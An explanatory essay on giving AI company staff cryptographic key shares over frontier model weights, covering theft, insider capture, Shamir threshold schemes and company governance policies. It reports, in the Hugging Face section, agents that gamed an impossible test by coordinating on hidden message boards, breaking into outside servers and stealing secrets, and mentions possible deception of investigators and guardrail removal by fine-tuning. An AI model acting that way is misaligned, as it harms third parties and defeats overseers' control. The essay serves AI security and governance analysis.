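# AI company employees and safety staff as holders of keys to model weights

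## Model weights and how a key to them can be shared

A frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable in existence, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without the company's safeguards. Some proposals would therefore lock the weights and split the key among several people, so that no one person could open the lock alone. These keyholders could be board members, outside auditors, government officials or the company's own employees. Employees work with the models every day and are available when a decision is urgent. But they also depend on the company for their pay, often own part of it, and answer to the leaders the lock is partly meant to restrain. The same is true of safety staff, whose job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of the company's models.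 How much any keyholder could prevent depends on the kind of lock.

### Why a copy is worth stealing

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular), says the largest models have between several hundred billion and a few trillion weights. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Producing them costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief gets the end product of that spending without doing the research.

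Someone who steals a model's weights can soon remove its safeguards. A company trains its model to refuse harmful requests, and the effects of that training are stored in the weights. A thief can undo them by fine-tuning, a short further round of training on chosen examples. Gekker and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on relatively few examples removed the refusals and left the model's abilities intact. This produces a guardrail-free model, a version without the training or filters that make it refuse. Unlike a user who tricks the public version into giving a few bad answers, a thief can keep this version permanently and pass it on.

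Model weights are easier to lock up than most of an AI company's secrets because they are a discrete file that the company can keep on a few well-guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which is scattered over code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

Many outsiders want a copy of a model's weights. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which summarizes a study that the company's chief executive wrote with the US research organization RAND, lists 38 distinct routes of attack, open to attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models, according to Defense One's *China is trying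 to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The firms used distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. The joint advisory, which the NSA announced, describes these campaigns as industrial in scale. They show how much rivals want what the weights contain, but distillation doesn't require access to the weights, so securing the file would not have prevented it.

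An employee may also help an outsider copy the weights, or may copy them alone. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists unauthorized copying of weights among the insider threats that a company's internal models make worse, because the person doing the copying can use those models as powerful tools.

### Insider capture

The second danger is insider capture, in which a company's leaders, or a few insiders, use its most capable models for ends that the company's rules or the law forbid. They don't need to steal anything, because the company already gives them access or will if they ask. The fullest account is *AI-Enabled Coups* by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (Forethought, 2025).

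Their argument starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. AI systems that do the same work as well or better remove that need, and with it the check on the dictator's power. On their account, this could go wrong in three ways. Leaders could build an AI workforce that obeys them alone. They could train hidden loyalties into systems that others rely on, and have each generation of models pass those loyalties to the next. Or a handful of people could gain exclusive access to abilities in weapons design, cyberattack and political strategy that nobody else can match. A chief executive might gain such access by asking for sole use of a new model on grounds of security or productivity, which would look like an ordinary management decision.

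A lock on weights bears on the last two of these, because planting a hidden loyalty means altering the weights, and the greatest advantage comes from a model without guardrails that only a few people can use. Forethought therefore asks that security hold against "even the most senior insiders", since senior executives may have the permissions that open such models, or may be able to demand them. This is unusual because corporate security normally takes orders from senior executives and protects the company from everyone else, but here it must also be able to stop the executives who appoint it.

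Forethought's suggestions include using interfaces that log every use of a guardrail-free model, requiring permission from several people, and not training such models at all. It also recommends that employees keep some influence over AI development after AI systems could replace them. That recommendation concerns decisions in general and does not mention key shares, but giving employees key shares would be one way to carry it out.

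All of this is a forecast based on invented scenarios. It depends on AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields, which the authors, writing in April 2025, considered far beyond the models of the day. They concede that a determined leader could remove many of the protections, but they argue that removal gets harder once a measure is established and takes little of researchers' time, and that many people who would abuse power are opportunists who act only if they get an easy chance. The second point seems to me the better argument for a lock, because an executive who could eventually dismantle it would still have to do so in front of colleagues.

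The risk of theft is a reason to let very few people near the weights, but insider capture requires a very small group with sole access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, states an aim that addresses both dangers, which is to limit the number of people who can *unilaterally* access weights. Many people can then take part in a decision to open the weights, as long as no one can open them alone.

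### Threshold schemes

The first step is to encrypt the weight file. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes an encrypted format that should keep an attacker who has the whole file and every available tool, but no key, from recovering anything useful. The format does not cover how to protect the key, so the remaining problem is to guard one short number instead of terabytes of data.

Encrypting the key as well only creates another key to guard. A single copy in a safe could be lost to fire, sabotage or the death of the one person with the combination, and every extra copy adds a risk of betrayal. The cryptographer Adi Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret* offers a solution. It begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks and each scientist would carry 252 keys, whereas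 Shamir's method gives each scientist one number.

His method, called a threshold or k-of-n scheme, splits the secret into n key shares. Any k shares can recover the secret, but k − 1 shares reveal nothing about it.

A small example shows how. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A dealer, who may be a person or a program, picks a random slope, say 3, and writes down the line 7 + 3x. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17, so that 19 counts as 2. The three shares are the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3:

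- holder 1 receives 7 + 3 = 10
- holder 2 receives 7 + 6 = 13
- holder 3 receives 7 + 9 = 16

The key is the height of the line at x = 0. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can find the key. Holders 1 and 2 have heights of 10 and 13, a rise of 3 over one step, and one step back from 10 gives 7. Holders 2 and 3 find the same rise, and two steps back from 13 also gives 7. Holders 1 and 3 find a rise of 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, so they get 7 as well.

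Holder 2, acting alone, knows only that the line has height 13 at x = 2. If the key were 0, a slope of 15 would fit, because 2 × 15 = 30, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. If the key were 5, a slope of 4 would fit, and if it were 12, a slope of 9. Each of the 17 possible keys has exactly one slope that fits, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely and holder 2 has learned nothing about the key. Without remainders, using ordinary whole numbers and a positive slope, holder 1 could tell from the share 10 that the key is below 10. The modulus must also be prime, so that the division in the recovery step always works.

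A larger threshold requires a curve instead of a line. Three points determine a parabola, so a parabola gives a 3-of-n scheme, and in general a k-of-n scheme uses a polynomial of degree k − 1. Real keys are numbers of up to about 78 digits, too large to guess. A dealer can add a holder without changing the other shares. In the example, a fourth share would be 7 + 12 = 19, which is 2 modulo 17. Holders can also replace all their shares with new shares of the same secret. *TeeDAO* (2026) describes this step, called re-sharing, for groups whose membership changes.

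The choice of k and n sets the balance between granting access that the keyholders should deny and denying access that they should grant. Opening takes k of the n keyholders, while blocking takes n − k + 1. In a 2-of-3 scheme, any two people can open or block; in a 4-of-5 scheme, opening takes four people and blocking takes two. Shamir thought such schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who must cooperate, which fairly describes the people an AI company might choose.

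The threshold in Shamir's scheme is a number of shares, which can differ from the number of people needed. In his main example, a company's check-signing machine needs any three executives' cards, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. In a variant, each vice-president gets two shares and the president three, so the president can sign alone. Both are 3-of-n schemes, so anyone judging a proposal for AI weights would need to know how many shares each person holds as well as the threshold.

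Two weak points remain. The dealer knows the whole secret, and a dealer who works for the chief executive could keep a copy. And in Shamir's check-signing design, the machine briefly rebuilds the full key before destroying it, so whoever controls the machine at that moment could record it. Newer methods fix both problems. In the multiparty encryption that *HE-OFT* (2026) uses, the participants generate the key jointly, and nobody ever forms the secret key, even when a quorum decrypts. The quorum can also make the result readable only by one chosen recipient. The mathematics of sharing a key is more mature than the rest of the problem. *Thetacrypt* (2025) offers joint decryption and joint signatures as a service, and the US standards agency NIST is standardizing protocols of this family.

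### Three things called "holding a key"

Proposals speak of employees "holding a key" when they mean very different degrees of control.

The weakest way to share a key is an approval in software, where the system grants access only after a second person clicks "approve". Two-party authorization, the rule that a second authorized person must approve an access request, is of this kind whenever ordinary software enforces it. So are the role-based permissions in RAND's table of controls for stored weights. Whoever administers the software can change these controls. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that cloud services have administrative interfaces through which operators can duplicate a service or rewrite its security policy. An administrator who takes instructions from the chief executive can change the rule from two approvals to one, or add a more compliant approver. Such a check still catches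 lone thieves and leaves a record, but it does little against someone who can give the administrator orders.

A cryptographic key share is stronger because no administrator can supply a missing share; the information does not exist anywhere else. If the threshold is three and only two holders agree, the file stays unreadable even if the chief executive orders it opened. This holds only if there is no readable copy elsewhere, and a newly trained model starts out readable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that for models with dangerous capabilities, the owner may wish to isolate the weights from the start of training, so that even the owner cannot reach them directly. Without a step like that, the shares protect one copy while a readable one remains in a research team's storage.

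The strongest version adds hardware that enforces the shares. Today's nearest equivalent is the trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. Such hardware can prove which code it is running. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes an arrangement in which a key-management authority releases a model's key only to machines that present this proof. This protects a company's weights from the cloud firm that hosts them, but the model provider writes the release policy, so the company's own leaders remain in charge of the rules.

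Gekker and colleagues propose going further with a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing on them inside its own casing. It would take in requests and return answers, but it would have no operating system, no general-purpose commands, and no instruction for reading the weights out. If its sensors detected a break-in, it would erase its contents. Existing sealed environments depend on dozens of components, any one of which can expose the weights if an attacker compromises it. The module would replace these with one device simple enough for engineers to verify mathematically.

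Nobody has built a security module that contains something close to a full AI chip; existing ones contain fairly simple circuits. Gekker and colleagues put a full module several years from production, and cite estimates of 18 months to four years for casings that could resist attack by a state. They leave open who would generate, hold and replace the module's keys, and warn that the answer has large consequences for policy. One possible answer is a threshold scheme, in which the module would carry out a sensitive command only if it came with a joint signature that takes at least k keyholders to produce.

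### Weights in use

A shared key has one large technical limit. Every model now in service must have its weights decrypted to run, because the computer multiplies the model's inputs by the weights' actual values. Pattern Labs and Anthropic state that running a model requires full access to decrypted weights. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on numbers that stay encrypted, would remove this limit, but they judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI services need. The version in *HE-OFT* requires extra work because each multiplication uses up one of a limited number of "levels", which the participants must keep restoring.

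A company that serves customers around the clock keeps decrypted weights in its servers' memory. The keyholders' consent matters when the servers load the model. After that, whoever administers the servers controls the weights. Unless the hardware requires fresh approval, a keyholder who later changes her mind cannot lock the weights again by withdrawing her share. Key shares still protect stored copies and control new uses of them.

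A secure weight module, which only answers requests, prevents an executive from carrying the weights away but not from querying the model. If the model has no guardrails, insider capture requires only a login. To guard against this, the module would also have to require several people's approval to start a session or to accept certain kinds of request.

### Acts that a key could gate

Four acts are the natural candidates for shared control, and a key share over the stored file covers each of them only in part.

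| Act | What a key share can prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Use of an encrypted copy without k holders | A copy taken from the memory of a running server |
| Running without safeguards | Loading a stored guardrail-free model | Switching off the filters around a model already loaded |
| Retraining | A new training run from the stored file | Changes to a copy that a research team already has open |
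| Release | Decrypting the file for publication or for a partner | Publication of a copy that someone has already decrypted |

Retraining is the hardest use of the weights to restrict. Forethought observes that any fine-tuning run could produce a model that breaks the original rules, and that technical staff fine-tune models all the time in ordinary research. If three people had to approve every run, the company would either slow down badly or end up with people approving runs without thinking. Forethought suggests requiring more people to approve projects that use a lot of computing power, which would spare small experiments the extra approvals. Hardware offers little help yet, since Gekker and colleagues report that work on sealed computing has concentrated on running models, and the inference-only device they describe could not retrain one.

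Requiring signatures is easier for a release, because releases are rare and the company plans them in advance, so a wait of a few days does little harm. If the company plans to publish the weights themselves, release is also the act where a refusal to sign matters most, because nobody can recall the copies that strangers have downloaded.

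## What staff can approve or refuse at AI companies now

Some AI company employees can already refuse a colleague access to model weights, and a few safety staff have a formal role in decisions to train or release a model. Security rules cover access to the weights, while company-wide safety policies cover training, internal use and release, so someone who holds one of these powers may not hold the other.

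### Asking for the weights

Anthropic describes its access rule in more detail than OpenAI does, mainly in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections that Anthropic adopted for its model Claude Opus 4 because the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

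Under ASL-3, an Anthropic employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification, and get authorization from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. Anthropic says this two-party authorization is meant to stop a thief who takes over one employee's account from reaching the weights. The rule also follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each person only the permissions a task requires. In plans from October 2024, still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) proposed ending standing high-level access to the weights. It also proposed research tools that don't expose the weights directly, so that fewer people would need to request access.

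Anthropic backs up the approval with two other controls. It logs security events centrally, with automatic alerts for suspicious activity, and its 2024 plans included fake model weights as bait. It also limits how fast data can leave the secure network, although in 2025 it called this control preliminary. At ten megabytes a second, for example, copying out the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model would take more than two days. Unlike an approver, a speed limit works the same way whoever is copying, but the people who set it can also raise it.

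Anthropic applies two-party authorization to "any employee needing access to model weights", which on a plain reading includes the chief executive. It describes the approval as peer review, but does not say who may give it or that the approver must work outside the requester's team or reporting line. A research director could apparently get approval from someone whose pay and promotion she decides.

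Anthropic also does not say how many people can approve a request, or whether someone who is refused can ask a different approver. Suppose any of 20 employees can approve another's request. This is equivalent to a 2-of-20 scheme, and a single refusal does little except leave a record, because blocking the request takes refusals from all 19 of the requester's colleagues. If each colleague would refuse an improper request 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, a persistent requester would still have about a 62 percent chance of finding one who agrees. If the system instead picked one approver and treated a refusal as final, the chance would be 5 percent.

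The documents contain less information about waivers. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks, so some exceptions existed. It did not say who could grant them or whether any applied to the weights. An administrator acting alone would have some difficulty changing the system itself, because Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that holds its weights and security infrastructure. Two administrators who follow the same executive's instructions would find it easier. The 2024 plans also put an Executive Risk Council, sponsored by the company's leaders, in charge of overseeing security.

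OpenAI's approval rule has become firmer but remains vague. Its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), says access to its models "may require additional approvals". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California and EU requirements, lists multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased weights, along with encryption, continuous monitoring and detailed logging. It does not specify how many people must approve, who they are, or whether senior executives need approval too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) adds that the company has reconfigured its research systems to reduce standing privileges.

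Google DeepMind raised its security standard in April 2026 with version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new standard as the second of RAND's five security levels plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The reviewer considered this an improvement.

### Which insiders the rules cover

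Anthropic's ASL-3 report classifies insiders by their access to systems that process model weights rather than by their skill. A "basic" insider has no access to these systems, even temporary. A "sophisticated" insider has standing access or can request temporary access. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to withstand basic insiders, but it placed sophisticated insiders out of scope, together with employees working for a foreign state. ASL-3 is therefore not designed to stop anyone who is eligible to request access under two-party authorization, including a chief executive who can make such a request.

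Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. Before then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. Anthropic's main fear about weapons was that large numbers of people would use a model without its safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards) was more likely than theft to cause this. It thought too few employees were capable of stealing a model to change the risk much. For models that speed up AI research, it worried mainly about sabotage by the AI systems themselves.

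That reasoning applies to weapons made by amateurs, where the danger grows with the number of users, but not to insider capture, which needs only one well-placed person. Anthropic did promise further work on more sophisticated insider threats in its ASL-3 announcement.

The version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams. Anthropic thinks a company with such AI should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the highest access would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. It expects this to require controls or monitoring that restrict employees "up to and including the company's CEO". Forethought asked for much the same in 2025.

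But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. On its own, it plans to log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for problems, including concerning behavior by insiders. Such a search might detect an executive's misuse of a model, but someone would still have to act on the finding. Anthropic does not say who would receive an alert about the chief executive.

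The recommendation becomes a commitment only if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses this threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic then promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument along the lines of its recommendations. Insider capture would also be most tempting when the company has a large lead, since nobody outside it would have an equal model. However, Anthropic itself would judge whether it was in the lead, and the commitment lapses when it no longer believes it is.

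OpenAI's framework of May 2026 covers employees and contractors, whom the company screens, trains and monitors for unusual activity, but OpenAI doesn't sort insiders into classes. In 2025 it wrote that its approach to models at its highest risk threshold, Critical, would have to withstand malicious actors inside the company as well as outside it. That requirement began to matter in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as its first model to reach the threshold, because of its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. The controls OpenAI had described two weeks earlier and those in its November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, are mostly about containing and monitoring the models themselves.

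### Powers over training, internal use and release

Safety staff can have three degrees of power over a decision. With advice, they give an opinion that the decision-maker may reject. With sign-off, the rules call for their approval, though a superior may be able to replace them or amend the rules. With a veto, their refusal stands unless someone outside management reverses it. The published policies contain the following powers:

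| Who | Power | Over what | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advice | Releases, major internal agents, training of the most dangerous models | The chief executive or a delegate |
| OpenAI's safety, security and research teams | Duty to pause | Model activity that sets off a top-priority alert | Not stated |
| OpenAI's board, through its Safety and Security Committee | Reversal | Decisions by OpenAI's leaders | Nobody in management |
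| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Sign-off, jointly with the chief executive | Risk assessments and the plans that rest on them | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind's internal governance body | Approval | Broad deployment | Unclear |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders from several departments. It reviews every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and agents for internal use if they represent a substantial increase in capability. It may also review an existing model again if OpenAI publishes the weights. The group reads reports on what the model can do and how well the safeguards work, then recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards. It settles some questions itself, such as whether an ambiguous case falls under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

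OpenAI's chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders can also decide without its Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". They appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes any final decisions within the group. A member who often recommends against release therefore needs the people she has opposed to reappoint her. OpenAI documents the group's reasoning, so there is a record of her objections, and employees can request a summary, with limits for highly sensitive material.

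OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is made up of directors and sits above the chief executive. It can examine decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse leaders' decisions. This is the strongest check in OpenAI's framework, but staff do not control it. Under the rules, a release does not need the committee's consent, and the Safety Advisory Group has no formal right to bring a disagreement to the committee.

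Since August 2026 some OpenAI staff have had something closer to a power to stop work. The company tightened its monitoring after its models exploited Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An unresolved alarm therefore leads to a pause, whereas leaders deciding on a release may accept the risk. OpenAI does not say who may restart the activity or whether an executive can overrule the pause. The alerts cover what a model does, such as gaining unauthorized access or trying to defeat safeguards, so they might not catch an executive who asked an obedient model for forbidden help.

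Anthropic gives one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, more formal authority than OpenAI gives its whole advisory group. The officer is responsible for carrying out Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which includes approving relevant decisions on developing and deploying models. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the officer give final approval to each report and together decide on any plans that follow from it. If both must agree, the officer can block a plan by withholding approval, but Anthropic doesn't call this a veto or say what happens if the two disagree. The policy doesn't prevent a founder or senior executive from holding the post.

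The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who choose some of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their explicit approval only when its case for going ahead depends heavily on the marginal-risk argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

Internal use is the easiest route to insider capture, and Anthropic does much of its reporting on it after the fact. A Risk Report covers an unreleased model only if the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models, and Anthropic has 30 days after recognizing such a model to publish an analysis. If Anthropic starts using a model internally between reports, it must discuss in the next report whether that decision looks reasonable in hindsight. The officer's general duty to approve deployment decisions may provide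 a check beforehand, but the policy doesn't specify which internal uses count as relevant.

According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, Google DeepMind requires a designated internal governance body to review and approve a safety case before the company deploys a model broadly. A safety case is a documented argument that the model is safe enough. That body could be a panel of independent-minded safety staff or a committee of executives, and the requirement concerns only broad deployment. The outside review of version 3.1 of the company's framework called the new governance section thin and criticized the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

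### What leaders can take back

Staff powers at OpenAI and Anthropic all rest on policies that management helps rewrite. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the company's framework and makes a recommendation, and the leaders then decide as usual. For OpenAI's newer framework, the legal department oversees the process, and directors see material changes "for oversight".

Anthropic makes it harder for its chief executive to act alone. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. Anthropic still issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. The February rewrite dropped a commitment to reduce the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Changes can also move power away from management. In April,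 Anthropic gave the trust the right to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

Company leaders also control safety posts and teams. OpenAI makes its chief executive, or a delegate, responsible for the resources that its safety framework needs. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, the published framework contains no rule that would have prevented leaders from disbanding the team. Anthropic promises to keep the post of Responsible Scaling Officer but doesn't say who appoints the officer or who can remove one.

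Ordinary employees can report violations at both companies. Anthropic promises several reporting channels, prompt investigation and protection against retaliation. The channels include at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a board member for complaints about that officer. Its policy has no similar provision for complaints about the chief executive, although Anthropic expanded the reporting channels in a separate document in early 2026. The policy does not let an employee who reports a violation suspend anyone's access during the investigation.

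The access rules are meant mainly to stop a lone employee or a thief with a stolen account, and they do that better than standing access does. They would also force a dishonest executive to involve at least one other person, if the company applies them to executives. But Anthropic and OpenAI describe approvals in software, and neither mentions giving staff key shares. Both companies encrypt their weights, but they don't say who holds the decryption keys or whether one executive could obtain them.

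## What staff know and how fast they can act

The case for staff keyholders is that they know more about the models than outsiders do and can act faster. A keyholder must understand what a request would release, judge the reason given for it, and answer while the answer still matters. If staff do all three better than outsiders, a group that includes them should make fewer wrongful openings, which grant access that the group should deny, and fewer wrongful refusals, which deny access that it should grant.

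Outsiders are at a disadvantage because the newest models exist only inside companies. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them. They warn that nobody could reliably judge from public evidence what a company does with such a system or how risky it is. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing a model just before its release comes too late to prevent misuse inside the company. An outside keyholder may first hear of a model when asked to unlock it.

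### A request at 2 a.m.

Suppose an AI company's chief executive messages the keyholders at 2 a.m. to ask for a copy of the newest model with its refusals removed. She writes that the company is under attack, that the ordinary version won't help the defenders, and that she needs the copy within an hour.

Such an emergency is plausible. After a break-in at the platform Hugging Face in July 2026, its team tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines.

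A safety researcher would probably know whether a guardrail-free version of the newest model already exists, since companies make such versions for testing. She could look up how well the model scored on hacking tests and whether an older, less dangerous one could do the job. She might also notice that the chief executive is asking for more than the emergency requires. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by sending requests to a "railfree" version on OpenAI's servers, without ever holding the weights. Defenders could work the same way, so she would have reason to be suspicious if the chief executive turned down remote access and insisted on a copy. But her knowledge of the model would not tell her whether anyone was attacking the company.

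A security engineer who is asked to copy a model could check whether the request is genuine. The engineer could look at the alerts and ask the people on call whether they are handling an incident and whether any of them requested the model. The engineer could also call the chief executive back on a known number and check which machine would receive the copy.

Even the engineer's checks could fail in a serious break-in. On July 19, 2026, OpenAI's own models gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nothing suggests the models impersonated an executive, but an attacker with that much access might be able to forge a request and interfere with the alerts the engineer would use to check it.

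An outside trustee could call the chief executive, ask her to put her reasons in writing and compare the request with the company's policy. He could also call the head of security, who works for her. If the emergency involved another company, he could get an independent check by calling that company. If the AI company itself were attacked, he would have little to go on within the hour except what its employees told him.

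The two employees could therefore check most of the request together, but neither could do it alone, because the researcher knows what the model can do and the engineer knows whether there is an emergency. The trustee could check very little of it.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face breach

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that staff can know a lot before anyone else does, and that their knowledge may have little effect. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must break into a program through a specified flaw. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to an unreleased research model that only a small number of its staff used.

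Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents, which are copies of a model working on their own with software tools, began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board inside an OpenAI server that stored software packages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They seem to have wanted information about how the test was scored.

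| Date in 2026 | What people inside OpenAI knew | What outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing public |
| June 27 | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents using the board; on-call staff let the test continue | Nothing public |
| July 5 | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the package server, and took it offline | Nothing public |
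| July 16 | Nobody had connected the tests with the break-in | Hugging Face announced an attack by AI agents but did not know which model ran them |
| July 20 | Staff matched stolen credentials and linked the break-in to OpenAI's models | Hugging Face confirmed the match |

In this case, insiders had earlier and better information than Hugging Face. Seven weeks before Hugging Face announced the attack, some of OpenAI's staff had seen the behavior that led to it. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but could not tell from its logs that the attacker was an unreleased model in another company's test.

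Staff saw early signs but did not prevent the attack. The on-call staff who investigated the June alert advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response didn't know about the message board, although one team had seen it in May and responders had found it again in June. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signs could have led to a quicker response.

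The attack also shows why hours can matter. Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they took less than 13 hours to gain high-level control of several groups of servers. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. A panel of outsiders that took a day to convene might have used up all of that time.

The urgent task in July was to stop models that were already running, which a key share over stored weights can't do. The staff also didn't finish quickly once they understood the problem. They made the link on July 20, reported the research models shut down and their weights locked by July 23, stopped all remaining training and use of the main model on July 25, and found one more version still running on July 29.

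OpenAI then brought in outsiders, whose experience gives some idea of how long a briefing takes. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly or query the main model, which OpenAI had locked away from its own researchers too. They asked for data and questioned nine OpenAI researchers, several of whom already knew that the models had been creating unauthorized message boards since at least May.

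OpenAI first gave the visitors about 285 records of agents' work and later a far more complete set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The visitors had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR says it could not rule out that those agents had misled them. The visitors also thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects until their third visit, when they learned it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. The visitors were specialists who had days to investigate, and a trustee with one hour would do worse.

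Even so, the visitors produced a detailed account of the attack, so outsiders can learn much of what staff know if they get the data and the time. They also needed staff to explain the data. Their technical contact was Tomek Korbak. OpenAI has since dismissed him and another safety researcher on the investigation (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*). Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". The events of May and June support this for staff in general, but OpenAI does not say whether the team that noticed the message board worked on safety, and the June alert went to security responders.

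### Who exposes corporate fraud

One incident at one company is weak evidence, and there is no larger record of AI company staff judging requests for weights. The nearest substitute is a study of fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2009, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) examines who first exposed frauds at large US companies.

In "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?", Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept only US companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed the suits that looked frivolous, which left 216 cases of alleged fraud. For each case they searched about 800 news articles for the person or organization that started the exposure, which was often not the one the press later celebrated. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition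 of the *Wall Street Journal* instead of Sherron Watkins, the employee widely known as the company's whistleblower. In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's management exposed the alleged fraud.

Employees exposed 17 percent of those 152 cases, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 percent, and journalists and industry regulators 13 percent each. Auditors exposed about 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, 7 percent. Employees' share may be larger, since some may have tipped off the journalists who got the credit.

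Access to inside information raised the chance that a given type of person would expose a fraud by 15 percentage points, which supports the claim that knowledge matters. However, this advantage disappeared when the economists gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, and they concluded that finding information is an obstacle only in smaller cases. This counts against the argument, because misuse of a frontier model would be a very large case. But a big listed company publishes accounts that journalists and investors can examine, while a 2 a.m. request for weights leaves no public trace. Outsiders would have much less to investigate, so inside knowledge should matter more for weights than it did for large frauds.

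Dyck and colleagues also observe that few if any frauds can happen without several employees knowing, yet employees exposed only about one in six of the cases. Money seems to explain part of this gap. In health care, where someone who reports fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the cases, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

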